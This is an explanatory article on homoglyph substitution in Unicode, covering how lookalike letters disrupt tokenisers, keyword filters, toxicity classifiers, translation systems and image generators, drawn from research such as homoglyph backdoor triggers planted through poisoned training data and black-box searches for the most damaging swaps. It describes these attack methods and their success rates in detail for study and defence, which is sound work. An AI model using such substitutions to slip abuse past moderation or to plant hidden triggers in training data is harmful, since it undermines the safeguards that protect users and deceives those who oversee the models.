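# Homoglyph substitution and its effects on hate-speech detection, machine translation and large language models

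## What is a homoglyph, and why does Unicode contain them?

A homoglyph is a character that looks identical or nearly identical to another character with a different number in Unicode, the standard almost all modern software uses to store text. The usual example is the Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic letter "а", used in Russian and Bulgarian. The two look identical in most fonts, but software treats them as different characters because their numbers differ. Homoglyph substitution means replacing letters in a word with such lookalikes. People can still read the word, but a search function, hate-speech filter, translation system or large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) receives different data.

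### Characters, code points and glyphs

A character is an abstract unit of writing, such as the small Latin letter a, whatever its shape on the page. Unicode gives every character a number called a code point, written as "U+" followed by the number in hexadecimal (base 16). Latin "a" is U+0061 (97 in decimal), and Cyrillic "а" is U+0430 (1072 in decimal).

An encoding turns code points into bytes for storage. In UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, Latin "a" takes one byte and Cyrillic "а" takes two, so replacing the Latin letter with the Cyrillic one makes a word one byte longer. A font then supplies the glyph, the shape that a screen or printer draws for the character. Type designers usually draw the same glyph for both letters, so readers can't see the difference. The code points still differ, and they are what gets passed on when someone copies the word, searches for it or feeds it to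 a model.

### Why Unicode codes lookalikes separately

Assigning one code to each shape would have prevented homoglyphs. Ken Whistler, who edits parts of the Unicode Standard, argues against this approach in a technical note written on his own responsibility (Whistler, 2023). Latin, Greek and Cyrillic share an ancestor in Phoenician, but he notes that people who read one of them regard the other two as foreign writing. They can recognize an A or a B in a Greek text and still be unable to read it.

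A more practical problem with merging lookalike letters is case conversion. Latin "B", Greek "Β" and Cyrillic "В" look alike as capitals, but their lowercase forms are "b", "β" and "в". If all three capitals shared a code point, a program that converts a word to lowercase would first have to work out which alphabet the writer meant. Whistler calls the result "an unholy mess". Sorting would have the same problem, since "В" is the third letter of the Russian alphabet and "B" is the second letter of the English one.

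Unicode also had to remain compatible with older character sets. Those sets had already added complete Greek or Cyrillic alphabets alongside the basic Latin letters, and Unicode had to convert files from them and back without loss. If it had merged the lookalikes, it could not have restored a document that mixed Russian and English. Whistler mentions one standard that did merge them, GSM 03.38, a 7-bit character set for mobile phones. It represents Greek capitals by their Latin lookalikes and omits small Greek letters. Such schemes never spread beyond their original, narrow purposes.

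By contrast, Unicode gives a Chinese character one code point even where Japanese and Chinese printers draw it a little differently, because readers in China, Japan and Korea regard the characters as one shared script. In both cases, the decision depends on which script a character belongs to, which shape alone does not determine.

The lookalikes are also permanent. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, says its stability policies have guaranteed since version 2.0 that no character will be removed. The standard is still growing. In May 2026 the Unicode Consortium (2026) announced 13,047 new characters for version 18.0, for a total of 172,848.

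### Three grades of likeness

Studies often use "homoglyph" for characters that vary widely in how closely they resemble the originals, and a result for one kind may not hold for another.

Homoglyphs in the strict sense are characters from different scripts that look nearly identical. Cyrillic а, с, е, о, р, х and у match Latin a, c, e, o, p, x and y in most fonts, and some Cyrillic letters not used in Russian, such as і, ј and ѕ, also match Latin letters. Greek has few lowercase letters that match Latin ones (omicron, and in some fonts nu) but more than a dozen capitals that do.

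Rough lookalikes are visibly different from the letters they replace. Cyrillic "в" looks like a small capital B, and people who substitute it for "b" rely on the reader to guess the word from context. The same is true of Greek "ε" used for "e".

Styled letters are Unicode characters that show ordinary letters in a special style, such as mathematical bold "𝐚" (U+1D41A) or full-width "ａ" (U+FF41). English readers can read them easily but can see that they aren't plain type. Unicode has the mathematical alphabets because a bold letter and a plain one can stand for different quantities in a formula. It has the full-width letters because East Asian character sets contained the Latin alphabet in two widths.

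Which grade matters depends on whom the writer wants to deceive. A fraudster with a fake web address has to fool people, so he needs twins. Someone who wants followers to read a slur that a filter misses has to fool only the software, so any legible substitute will do. Software can also reverse some grades more easily than others, so averaging a system's results over Cyrillic twins and bold letters can hide which of the two it failed on.

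Whether two characters look alike also depends on the font. In italic type, Cyrillic "т" looks like a Latin "m", and Greek alpha looks like "a" only in italics. Many sans-serif fonts draw small "l" and capital "I" almost identically, while most serif fonts distinguish "l" from the digit "1". Sometimes a font has no glyph for a letter, and the software takes one from another font. Windows did this with Armenian before Windows 7, so an Armenian letter inside a Latin word could look noticeably different from the letters around it. A list of homoglyphs therefore depends on which fonts its compilers looked at.

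The list that most people start from is the confusables list, the Unicode Consortium's published table of characters that are easily mistaken for one another. Each line maps one character to another that stands for its shape: Cyrillic "с" (U+0441), for instance, to Latin "c" (U+0063). Davis and Suignard (2025), in *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, the standard that governs the list, divide confusable strings by script:

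- Single-script confusables can both belong to one script. Croatian "ljeto" (summer) has two spellings in Latin letters, one of which uses a single character for "lj".
- Mixed-script confusables have no script in common. An example is "paypal" beside "pаypаl", where the second word contains Cyrillic "а".
- Whole-script confusables are mixed-script confusables in which each string keeps to one script, as with Latin "scope" and the entirely Cyrillic "ѕсоре".

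"Pаypаl" is also mixed-script text, which is a word or longer text whose letters come from more than one writing system. A program can detect this mixture without comparing letter shapes. It can't detect "Ѕсоре" this way, because all the letters in that word come from the same writing system.

The list does not grade how alike two characters are. If one character resembles a second and the second resembles a third, the list treats the first and third as confusable too. For example, it links a Coptic letter to Latin "c" through a Greek letter. Davis and Suignard accept that this approach will sometimes be too inclusive. They say that measuring how close characters are would take far more computation and more sophisticated data.

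### Equivalence and the four normalisation forms

Unicode also formally links some characters as variants of the same thing, and *Unicode Normalization Forms* (Whistler, 2026) describes two such links. Canonical equivalence holds between characters or sequences that represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave alike, such as "Ç" as one code point and "C" followed by a separate cedilla. Compatibility equivalence is weaker because the same abstract character may differ in appearance or behaviour, as with the superscript "⁹" and the plain "9".

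Normalisation means replacing variant characters with one standard character. Strictly, Unicode normalisation means converting text to one of four official forms. The table applies each form to Whistler's example, the German word "Äffin" (female ape), typed with "Ä" as one character and "ffi" as one joined character, the ligature "ﬃ" (U+FB03).

| Form | Operation | Result for "Äﬃn" |
|---|---|---|
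| NFD | Canonical decomposition | A + ◌̈ + ﬃ + n |
| NFC | Canonical decomposition, then canonical composition | Ä + ﬃ + n |
| NFKD | Compatibility decomposition | A + ◌̈ + f + f + i + n |
| NFKC | Compatibility decomposition, then canonical composition | Ä + f + f + i + n |

The Unicode Consortium recommends normalizing text to NFC or NFD for exact comparison and suggests NFKC or NFKD for loose matching. NFKC and NFKD turn full-width and mathematical bold letters into plain ones. None of the four forms undoes a swap between Latin "a" and Cyrillic "а", because Unicode doesn't define the two letters as equivalent.

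### Neighbouring tricks

Experiments with homoglyphs often include several other ways of disguising text. Misspellings ("haet") and digit-for-letter spellings ("h4te") change what the reader sees. Some digit swaps can also be homoglyphs, since the confusables list pairs the digit "1" with small "l", which many fonts draw alike. Reordering controls are characters that set the direction of text for scripts such as Hebrew and Arabic, and they can be misused to make the order on the screen differ from the order in the file. Invisible characters are part of the text, but fonts do not draw them.

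Invisible characters differ from homoglyphs in that they are inserted between letters rather than substituted for them. Microsoft (2026) reported a phishing campaign that used Unicode's tag characters (U+E0000 to U+E007F), an invisible and now largely deprecated set that mirrors the ordinary keyboard characters. The e-mails offered business loans, and the senders had placed one tag character inside words such as "funding", so that a filter received "fun", a tag and "ding". A Microsoft search rule, written to find e-mails with hidden instructions to AI assistants, matched roughly 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day, but the sampled messages contained no such instructions.

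Every visible letter in that "funding" was the correct Latin one, so software could repair the word by deleting the extra character, and a table of lookalikes would have been no use. Deleting the Cyrillic "а" from "bаnk" would remove a letter that the reader needs. The episode is weak evidence that the trick works, because Microsoft counted messages that contained the characters, not messages that got past a filter because of them. Microsoft also says that layers of its product that did not rely on the tags flagged over 99% of these messages.

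### From domain names to language models

Lookalike characters first caused public trouble in web addresses. In July 2000 a scam aimed at customers of the payment service PayPal used "paypaI.com", in which a capital i, typed on an ordinary English keyboard, replaces the l. Internationalised domain names, which allow letters from other scripts, made many more lookalikes available. In December 2001 Evgeniy Gabrilovich and Alex Gontmakher of the Technion in Israel published "The Homograph Attack", for which they had registered a version of Microsoft's domain name containing Cyrillic letters. (Security writers often use "homograph" for such lookalikes, but in linguistics it means a word spelled like another with a different meaning.) In 2005 a demonstration at the hacker conference Shmoocon used a version of PayPal's domain name with a single Cyrillic "а" and showed that browsers would follow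 the link. Registries and browser makers have since restricted names that mix scripts.

Spammers have also used homoglyphs to evade filters that search for particular words. Such a filter misses a word when a lookalike with a different code point replaces one of its letters. Microsoft describes this as a long-standing technique. Researchers later tested the same substitutions on classifiers that learn from examples instead of relying on keyword lists, and then on translation systems and large language models.

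### Precision, recall and F1

Most studies of detectors express the damage in three figures. Take an invented filter and 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful. The filter flags 80 posts: 60 hateful ones and 20 harmless ones. Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct, here 60 out of 80, or 0.75. Recall is the share of true items that the filter flags, here 60 out of 100, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

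F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a filter cannot get a high F1 by flagging every post, or by flagging only the one post it scores as most likely to be hate speech.

Now suppose the people who wrote the hateful posts swap in Cyrillic letters. The filter catches only 15 of the 100 and still flags the same 20 harmless posts.

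| Measure | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy (share of all posts judged correctly) | 94% | 89.5% |

Precision falls even though the filter raises no new false alarms, because it makes fewer correct flags while the old false alarms remain. Accuracy hardly changes because 900 of the 1,000 posts are harmless, so a filter that flagged nothing would still score 90%. Some studies report macro F1, which averages the F1 for hateful posts with the F1 for harmless ones. In this example, macro F1 drops only from 0.82 to 0.58, even though the filter now misses 85 of every 100 hateful posts.

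## What happens inside a language system when a letter is swapped?

Before a filter, translation system or chatbot can process a text, it has to divide the stored bytes into units and look those units up. A homoglyph interferes with this step. For example, replacing the first "e" in "peace" with Cyrillic "е" (U+0435) changes the bytes from 70 65 61 63 65 to 70 D0 B5 61 63 65, where each pair of hexadecimal digits stands for one byte. The reader still sees five letters, and four of them keep their original bytes. How much of the word the system can still match depends on how it divides text.

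### Keyword lists and whole-word vocabularies

A keyword filter requires an exact match, so it treats "pеace" like any other word that isn't on its list and doesn't indicate that the word almost matched.

Search engines without a specific defence have the same weakness. Boucher's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024), gives the example of "dog" written with a Cyrillic letter for the "d" and a Greek one for the "o". A search for that spelling brings up pages that use it, which an ordinary search for "dog" is unlikely to show. Boucher tried homoglyphs and other hidden changes on Google, Bing and the open-source engine Elasticsearch, and reports that he could manipulate the results of all three.

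Early neural language systems kept a vocabulary of whole words. Each word had a number that pointed to an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that training adjusts until words with similar uses have similar vectors. Any word outside the vocabulary became the unknown token. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a vocabulary of |V| words in which every word outside it gets the number |V| + 1. "Pеace" with a Cyrillic "е" then has the same number as a typing error or a rare surname, so the model receives the information that a word was there, but not which word.

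### WordPiece and byte-pair encoding

Most later systems divide rare words into smaller pieces, so a word missing from the vocabulary isn't automatically treated as unknown. The two best-known methods are WordPiece and byte-pair encoding (BPE). All five open-source models that Boucher tested use one or the other.

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that many text classifiers build on, uses WordPiece to split words into pieces. WordPiece starts at the left of a word, takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that fits, and continues from there. "Pеace" with a Cyrillic "е" might become "p", "е" and "ace". If no piece fits at some point, WordPiece replaces the whole word with one unknown token, even if it could have matched the other letters, so a single swapped letter can erase the word.

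Li and colleagues show this happening in BERT's tokeniser. They took an insulting English sentence that the tokeniser normally splits into seven tokens and replaced three letters in the first word, then three in the middle of the sentence, then three in the last word. Each time, the tokeniser replaced the affected word with one unknown token and left the other words unchanged. In the last word, that one token replaced two original pieces.

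Whether a swap produces an unknown token or a set of fragments depends on the vocabulary. If a WordPiece vocabulary includes Cyrillic "е", it can split "pеace" into pieces; otherwise, the word becomes an unknown token. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of attacks on automatic fact-checkers, also states that characters outside a model's dictionary lead to unknown tokens or incorrect word pieces.

BPE builds words up from smaller units. During training, the tokeniser finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a body of text, joins them into one unit, and repeats this thousands of times. It then applies the resulting list of merges, in order, to any new text. The table uses an invented list of four merges.

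| Merge | "peace" | "pеace" with Cyrillic "е" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | p · e · a · c · e | p · е · a · c · e |
| e + a | p · ea · c · e | p · е · a · c · e |
| c + e | p · ea · ce | p · е · a · ce |
| p + ea | pea · ce | p · е · a · ce |
| pea + ce | peace | p · е · a · ce |

The plain word "peace" becomes one token, while the altered word becomes four. The first merge fails because the letter before "a" is no longer a Latin "e". The third and fourth merges fail because they need the result of the first. A tokeniser of this kind that lacks Cyrillic "е" would replace only that letter with an unknown token and keep "p", "a" and "ce".

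### Byte-level tokenisers

Many current large language models run BPE on bytes instead of characters. Their vocabulary starts with all 256 possible byte values, so they can represent any text and need no unknown token. Cyrillic "е" enters as two bytes, D0 and B5. If the tokeniser has learned to merge them, "pеace" becomes four tokens; otherwise, it becomes five.

Cyrillic "е" is so common in Russian that most such tokenisers have probably learned the merge. Rarer letters are more likely to be split into separate bytes. *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (2026) shows how the tokeniser of GPT-OSS, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI, divides the Ukrainian word "обґрунтування" (justification). Four of the six resulting tokens contain several whole letters each, but the letter "ґ" (bytes D2 91) is split into two one-byte tokens, neither of which is a character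 by itself.

Cyrillic words take more tokens because of the text that developers use to train tokenisers. *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026) notes that Cyrillic byte sequences are less frequent in mostly English data. BPE therefore learns fewer and shorter merges for them. The study compared Cyrillic and Latin spellings of 8.37 million word forms in five languages, and found that which spelling needed extra tokens depended on which script was dominant on the web for that language.

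Tokenisers also differ in how well they cover Cyrillic. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) examined 12 Ukrainian legal terms. Llama 3.3's tokeniser split each into an average of 3.6 tokens, GPT-4o's into 4.2, DeepSeek's into 5.4 and Qwen3's into 6.6. Vocabulary size didn't explain the differences, since Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3 both have about 128,000 entries. But these terms were entirely Cyrillic. In "pеace", the Cyrillic letter has Latin neighbours, so merges that join several Cyrillic letters don't apply, and the tokenisers may differ less on such a word than the averages suggest.

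### Lost words and weak substitutes

A swap can turn a word into an unknown token, which removes the word's identity completely. The model may still infer "peace" from the other words in a sentence such as "The two countries signed a … treaty". If the sentence contains little besides the altered word, the model has almost nothing to infer it from.

The fragments keep the information, because "p", "е", "a" and "ce" still spell the word for anyone who knows what each stands for. But the model learned how "peace" is used from the single token, and the fragments rarely appeared in this order in its training data. Boucher similarly argues that when a vocabulary happens to contain the altered spelling, the model uses a less common vector, which is likely to perform worse because it was trained on fewer examples.

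In extreme cases the vector may have had hardly any training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains that developers usually train the tokeniser separately, on a smaller dataset than the model's. A sequence can therefore be frequent enough in the smaller dataset to get its own token, yet be rare or absent in the model's training data. The study calls these tokens "under-trained" and found a way to identify them automatically in open-weight models.

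That explanation suits rare letters better than it suits Cyrillic "е". A model exposed to a lot of Russian has a well-trained vector for "е", but it learned that vector from Russian words. In "pеace", the letter is unusual because it sits between a Latin "p" and a Latin "a". If the training data was varied enough, it may have included such mixtures, or the model may have learned which letters look alike. Large language models recover many altered words, although *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found homoglyphs that popular ones failed to recognise. Smaller classifiers lose much more accuracy than large language models.

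The effect also depends on which word is altered. *Fact-Saboteurs* used a search program to find the homoglyphs, invisible characters and control characters that most reduced a BERT classifier's score for the correct answer, within a fixed limit on how much the text could be altered. The changes it found were often to names and main verbs, the words on which the truth of a claim depended. Replacing "the" with an unknown token would have done far less damage. Changes to the names and verbs also affected the separate step in which the fact-checker looks for evidence.

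Boucher expects some harm to spread beyond the altered word, because transformer models interpret each token using the others and may treat the neighbours of an unknown token differently. He says the exact cause varies between models. He also points out that an attacker could slow a system down by choosing homoglyphs that take longer to process, without making the text look any longer.

### Normalisation before the tokeniser

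Some systems clean up text before tokenising it, which may undo a swap. Two common steps are NFKC normalisation, which turns styled letters into plain ones, and accent stripping. Their effects on "peace" depend on which character replaces the first "e".

| Replacement for the first "e" | After accent stripping | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| Accented "é" (U+00E9) | Latin "e" | "é" |
| Full-width "ｅ" (U+FF45) | Full-width "ｅ" | Latin "e" |
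| Cyrillic "ё" (U+0451) | Cyrillic "е" | Cyrillic "ё" |
| Cyrillic "е" (U+0435) | Cyrillic "е" | Cyrillic "е" |

Neither step changes Cyrillic "е" into the Latin letter, so the best imitation in the table survives both. The differences complicate comparisons between models. If an experimenter draws replacements from a list that includes styled letters, a model with built-in NFKC will convert those back to ordinary letters before processing the text. It may then look more robust than another model even though its vectors and training are no better.

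### Miscounted words in collections of text

The same problem affects software that only counts words, such as the programs linguists use to list words and their frequencies in corpora (large collections of text). In *Data interference*, Di Cristofaro (2025) tested three of these programs, AntConc, LancsBox X and Sketch Engine, on a file of 8,160 single characters and then on 6,163 Instagram posts that 13 fashion brands published in 2022. The posts totalled about 200,000 tokens and contained 899 characters that he classed as homoglyphs, 765 of them in posts by Forever 21.

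The clearest case was the brand name "Chloé", which occurred 267 times. In 256 cases the final letter was a single character, and in the other 11 it was an "e" followed by a separate accent. AntConc and LancsBox X listed these as two different words. A researcher who looked up only the common form would miss 4% of the mentions and have no visible reason to suspect it. The two programs also treated the ligature "ﬁ" as a single unit, so a search for "fi" didn't find it, and they counted 18 versions of each capital letter separately.

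Sketch Engine applies NFKC itself, but Di Cristofaro found that it left a few unusual characters unconverted. In the test file, it counted 44 instances of "c" and 35 of "q", where complete normalisation would give 45 and 37. When a brand wrote "PRESIDENT'S" in styled letters, Sketch Engine changed the letters to plain ones but kept "president's" as one word, although it normally separates the possessive ending. Di Cristofaro suspects that the program doesn't divide the text again after normalising it.

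His own procedure normalises each altered token and then tokenises the result again. After this, the word lists from all three programs matched the source. A tag in the file can preserve the original spelling for anyone studying the styling.

Di Cristofaro uses "homoglyph" for characters that NFKC converts and leaves out lookalikes from different scripts, so his figures don't measure how many Cyrillic or Greek lookalikes the posts contained. He argues that such lookalikes depend on the font and mislead only the human eye. That seems wrong for a program that counts words, which would list "Pеace" and "peace" as two entries whatever the font, as happened with "Chloé".

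### When the foreign letter adds a meaning

In the cases so far, the replacement letter only removed information. It can also add associations from the training texts in which it appears. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, using OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and the open-source Stable Diffusion, which both generate images from a written description called a prompt.

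The researchers took a word that hardly affects the content, such as "a" or "of", and replaced one letter with a lookalike from another script. DALL-E 2 normally produced cities in various styles for "A city in bright sunshine". When the "A" was a Greek capital alpha, the cities had traditional Greek architecture, and two of the four pictures resembled Athens. Replacing the "o" in "A photo of an actress" with a Korean, Indian or Arabic lookalike shifted faces, clothing and jewellery towards stereotypes of that culture. "A photo of a flag" usually produced American flags, but a Greek letter led to Greek flags and a Cyrillic one to flags from various European countries. The researchers chose which prompts to show, but they printed all four pictures from each query rather than selecting the best.

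To put numbers on the effect, they wrote 30 short prompts: ten about people, ten about buildings and ten about other matters such as food and clothing. For each prompt, Stable Diffusion 1.5 made ten pictures with a foreign letter added and ten without it, from the same random starting points. A separate model, OpenCLIP, then measured how well each picture fitted a version of the prompt that named the culture, for example "A small Greek town". The measure, called Relative Bias, is the average proportional increase in fit:

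Relative Bias = (1/N) × Σ [S(x̃ᵢ, zᵢ) − S(xᵢ, zᵢ)] / S(xᵢ, zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the prompt that names the culture, xᵢ the picture made without the foreign letter, x̃ᵢ the picture made with it, and N the number of comparisons. S is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A Relative Bias of 50% means the foreign letter raises the pictures' similarity to the prompt that names the culture by 50% on average.

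All five letters in the test moved the pictures towards the expected culture. The Greek letter mainly affected buildings, the Korean and African ones strongly affected people, and the Arabic one affected all three groups of prompts. The Cyrillic letter had the weakest effect, but it was still noticeable. These prompts contained the foreign letter as an extra word ("A small ο town", with a Greek omicron), so the scores measure the letter's own associations, not the effect of swapping it for another letter inside a word. The evidence for that effect consists of sample pictures.

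Struppek and colleagues traced the effect to the text encoder, the part of an image generator that turns the prompt into vectors. Both generators used an encoder called CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. CLIP gives letters from the same script similar vectors. The researchers subtracted the vector of a Latin letter from that of a Korean or Arabic one and added the difference to the vector of an ordinary English prompt. The pictures shifted towards the corresponding culture, although the prompt contained no non-Latin letters. This is good evidence that the encoder causes the effect, since the rest of the generator stayed the same.

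They also ran the Word Embedding Association Test to check whether words like "Athens" lie closer to Greek letters, relative to Latin ones, than words like "Washington" do. Each word's score is its average similarity to the Latin letters minus its average similarity to the Greek ones. The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' mean scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores over all the words. It is zero if there is no association and can't exceed 2 when the groups are the same size.

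| Script | d in CLIP | p-value | d in multilingual CLIP | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 1.81 | 0.0003 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Cyrillic | 1.86 | 0.0003 | −0.46 | 0.81 |
| Arabic | 1.81 | 0.0003 | −0.24 | 0.67 |
| Korean | 1.61 | 0.0006 | −0.23 | 0.66 |
| African letters | 1.07 | 0.021 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The right-hand columns show no significant association for a version of the encoder trained on a hundred languages. The researchers conclude that multilingual training may prevent the problem. In mostly English data, a Greek letter appears mainly in captions about Greece, so the model learns to associate the letter with Greek culture. A model trained on Greek texts about all kinds of subjects is less likely to learn that association. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the multilingual version also builds on a different language model, XLM-RoBERTa, and the researchers didn't generate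 pictures with it.

The cultural shift in the pictures requires a tokeniser that distinguishes between foreign letters. If the encoder had represented them all by the same unknown token, a Greek and a Korean letter would have had the same effect.

A swap in an important word could instead keep the object it named out of the image. Given "Big Ben in the rain" with a Cyrillic "В", DALL-E 2 drew rainy places without Big Ben or any similar monument. This worked for every object the researchers tried, although a name of several words, such as "New York", needed a foreign letter in each word.

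Longer prompts and explicit details such as "blonde hair" weakened the effect, while additional foreign letters made it stronger again. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, a later version, the Cyrillic and African letters lost almost all their influence, but the Korean one seemed to gain some. A letter's associations could also differ between models. The character "ọ", which occurs in Vietnamese and several African languages, led to Vietnamese features in DALL-E 2 and African ones in Stable Diffusion.

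Struppek and colleagues warn that a tool for writing prompts could secretly insert such letters to produce racist pictures. They also mention that people could add a letter from their own script to avoid the generators' Western defaults, which some might welcome. To reduce the bias, they trained the encoder for another 500 steps to give prompts containing any of five lookalikes the same vectors as the plain versions. This removed almost all of the measured bias for those letters. Picture quality barely changed, going from 17.05 to 17.22 on a scale where lower is better.

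### Lookalikes as hidden triggers

The associations in CLIP arose by accident, but someone who can add examples to a model's training data can create one deliberately, usually called a backdoor. The attacker adds examples that contain a particular mark, the trigger, and pairs each with the answer they want. The model learns to give that answer whenever the trigger appears. It behaves normally otherwise, so an ordinary test doesn't reveal the problem.

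Li and colleagues used homoglyphs as the trigger. People who check the training data are unlikely to notice them, whereas an odd word or a misspelling would stand out. The tokeniser turns the altered word into an unknown token, which is rare in clean English and therefore easy for a model to learn as a signal. The trigger can be in any word, even an unimportant one, because the model doesn't respond to the word's meaning.

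The attack was tested on three systems. It succeeded against a BERT classifier for toxic comments if the classifier judged a toxic comment with the trigger to be harmless. It succeeded against an English-to-French translation system if the system inserted a false sentence about an election into its translation, and against a system that answered questions about a passage if that system gave a fixed answer chosen in advance.

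| System | Share of training data with the trigger | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic-comment classifier | 0.3% (87 comments) | 97.91% |
| English–French translation | 0.05% | Close to 100% |
| Question answering | 0.03% (27 questions) | Over 90% |

The percentages are small, but the translation system had almost 41 million training pairs, so 0.05% is about 20,000 altered sentences. The researchers added the trigger by fine-tuning existing models and didn't train any from scratch.

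Performance on ordinary text hardly changed. The classifier's AUC was 94.80% without the backdoor and 95.25% with it. AUC is the probability that a random toxic comment gets a higher toxicity score than a random harmless one. The quality of ordinary translations also rose slightly.

The number of altered letters made some difference. With 3% of the classifier's training data altered, changing one letter at the start of a comment succeeded in 83.70% of cases, and changing four succeeded in 99.45%. The translation system was more sensitive to position. It had learned the trigger at the beginning of sentences, where three altered letters worked 99.8% of the time. The rate fell to 35.6% when the altered letters were in random places and to 5.7% when they were at the end. The model had evidently learned the position of the unknown tokens as well as their presence.

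Li and colleagues acknowledge that a simple spelling check can stop this attack by finding the altered words so that they can be removed before training. The check takes time, though, and may delete special characters that belong in a mathematical formula. Normalisation would also catch some triggers. In the researchers' translation example, the first three letters of "Unfortunately" are a bold italic "U", a Gothic "n" and a typewriter-style "f", all from Unicode's mathematical alphabets. Applying NFKC to the training data would have erased that trigger even if the developer didn't know it was there.

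The results date from 2021 and depend on tokenisers that produce unknown tokens. A byte-level tokeniser would instead give the model a sequence of rare but distinct tokens. A model could in principle also learn these as a trigger, but the success rates in the table don't show how easily.

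## How badly do text classifiers fail in controlled tests?

The backdoor attacks of Li and colleagues required access to a model's training data, but most people who want to get a text past a classifier can change only the text. To measure the effect of such changes, researchers take texts that a classifier judges correctly, replace some letters and run the classifier again. Their results vary widely, partly because some researchers replaced letters at random while others used a search program to find the most harmful swaps.

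### Random lookalikes

Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, tested random replacement. Their program, VIPER, goes through a text one character at a time and replaces each with probability p, choosing from up to 20 lookalikes. It needs no information about the system under test. The researchers compiled the lookalikes in three ways:

- By image: a program draws each character as a grid of 24 × 24 pixels and treats the 576 brightness values as a vector. Characters with similar vectors count as lookalikes. This sometimes replaces a letter with a different one, such as "h" with "b".
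- By name: every Unicode character has an official name, such as LATIN SMALL LETTER A. Characters count as lookalikes if their names mention the same letter in the same case. This lets in some poor matches, such as Cyrillic "и" for "i".
- By hand: each letter has one replacement, the same letter with an accent or other mark above or below it, such as "ĉ" for "c".

Few of these are strictly homoglyphs. Eger and colleagues mention that they could have used Cyrillic "а" for Latin "a", but chose accented letters for their easiest set. Stripping accents would reverse most of the substitutions in that set.

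Six university employees and students with native or near-native English tried to type the original sentences from the altered ones. Even with p at 0.8, they got at least 93% of the characters right on average with every replacement set. With the hand-picked set, they restored 75% of the sentences perfectly, compared with 72.5% when they copied unaltered sentences. Mistakes in copying unaltered text were especially common with quotation marks.

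Software did much worse. The researchers tested four tasks and expressed each result as a share of the score on clean text:

s*(p) = s(p) / s(0)

Here s(p) is the score when the program replaces each character with probability p. The table gives results for lookalikes chosen by name.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Converting spelling to pronunciation | Lost 40% of its clean score at p = 0.1 |
| Labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on | Three systems fell below 60% of their clean score at p = 0.4 |
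| Grouping words into phrases | Fell even more steeply than word labelling |
| Classifying toxic comments | Lost 30% of its clean score only at p = 0.9 |

The largest loss in any task was 82%.

A small p can alter a large share of the words. If each letter is replaced independently with probability p, a word of n letters has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of containing at least one replacement. For a five-letter word, that is 41% when p is 0.1 and 92% when p is 0.4. A system that must label every word therefore has few intact words to work with at p = 0.4. A toxic comment, however, may contain several offensive words, and one intact word may be enough for a classifier to flag the comment.

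Another reason the loss for toxic comments is small is that Eger and colleagues measured it in AUC, on which random guessing scores 0.5 instead of zero. Losing 30% would take a classifier from, say, 0.95 to 0.67, which is more than halfway to random guessing.

They also measured how the swaps changed each comment's toxicity level, which is the sum of the six probabilities their classifier gives for categories such as insult and threat. At p = 0.1, the level fell for 24.1% of toxic comments and rose for only 3.2% of harmless ones, so the swaps were much more likely to hide abuse than to cause false alarms. Altering the offensive word in one example reduced the level from 3.29 to 0.11, while altering "he" in another hardly changed it. The researchers listed 20 offensive words and found that VIPER had altered at least one of them in 55% of the successful cases.

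The software's scores fell by almost the same amount with the hand-picked set as with the name-based one, although people found the hand-picked set much easier to read. This is expected because tokenisers don't use a character's shape.

### Searching for the most harmful swaps

VIPER makes many of its replacements in words like "he", where they have little effect. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) instead searched for the few changes that would do the most damage, a method *Fact-Saboteurs* later used too.

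They assume a "black box" threat model, in which the attacker can submit any number of texts and see the model's output but not its internal workings. If f is the model, x the original text and p(x) the altered one, an untargeted attack succeeds when the output changes at all, so that f(p(x)) ≠ f(x). A targeted attack succeeds only when f(p(x)) = t, where t is an output the attacker chose beforehand.

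The perturbation budget is the number of changes the attacker may make to one text. Boucher and colleagues tried every budget from zero to five. They tested homoglyphs, invisible characters, reordering controls and deletions (an extra letter followed by a backspace), using only one type in each text. For the homoglyphs, they used a Unicode Consortium list of characters meant to share the same shape. This list is stricter than the confusables list, so their homoglyph results apply to near-perfect lookalikes.

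They searched with differential evolution, a method that improves a set of candidate solutions by trial and error:

1. The program makes 32 random versions of the text, all within the budget.
2. It runs the model on each and records how far the output moved in the desired direction.
3. It combines the positions and characters used in some versions to make new ones, and keeps a new version if it does at least as well as the one it would replace.
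4. After at most ten rounds, it returns the best version.

With these settings, the program runs the model roughly 350 times per text. It doesn't check every possible swap, so it may miss the most harmful one. Boucher explains in his thesis that each point in the graphs is the best result from one limited search, averaged over all the texts. The researchers call their results a lower bound because an attacker with more computing time could probably do better.

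### Two toxicity classifiers

The first moderation test used IBM's open-source Toxic Content Classifier and 250 sentences from Wikipedia discussions that human raters had labelled toxic. The search program had access to the classifier's probabilities and took an average of 18 seconds per sentence. Boucher and colleagues report that homoglyphs, reordering controls and deletions reduced the classifier's performance "by up to 75%". Invisible characters had no effect, probably because the tokeniser discards them.

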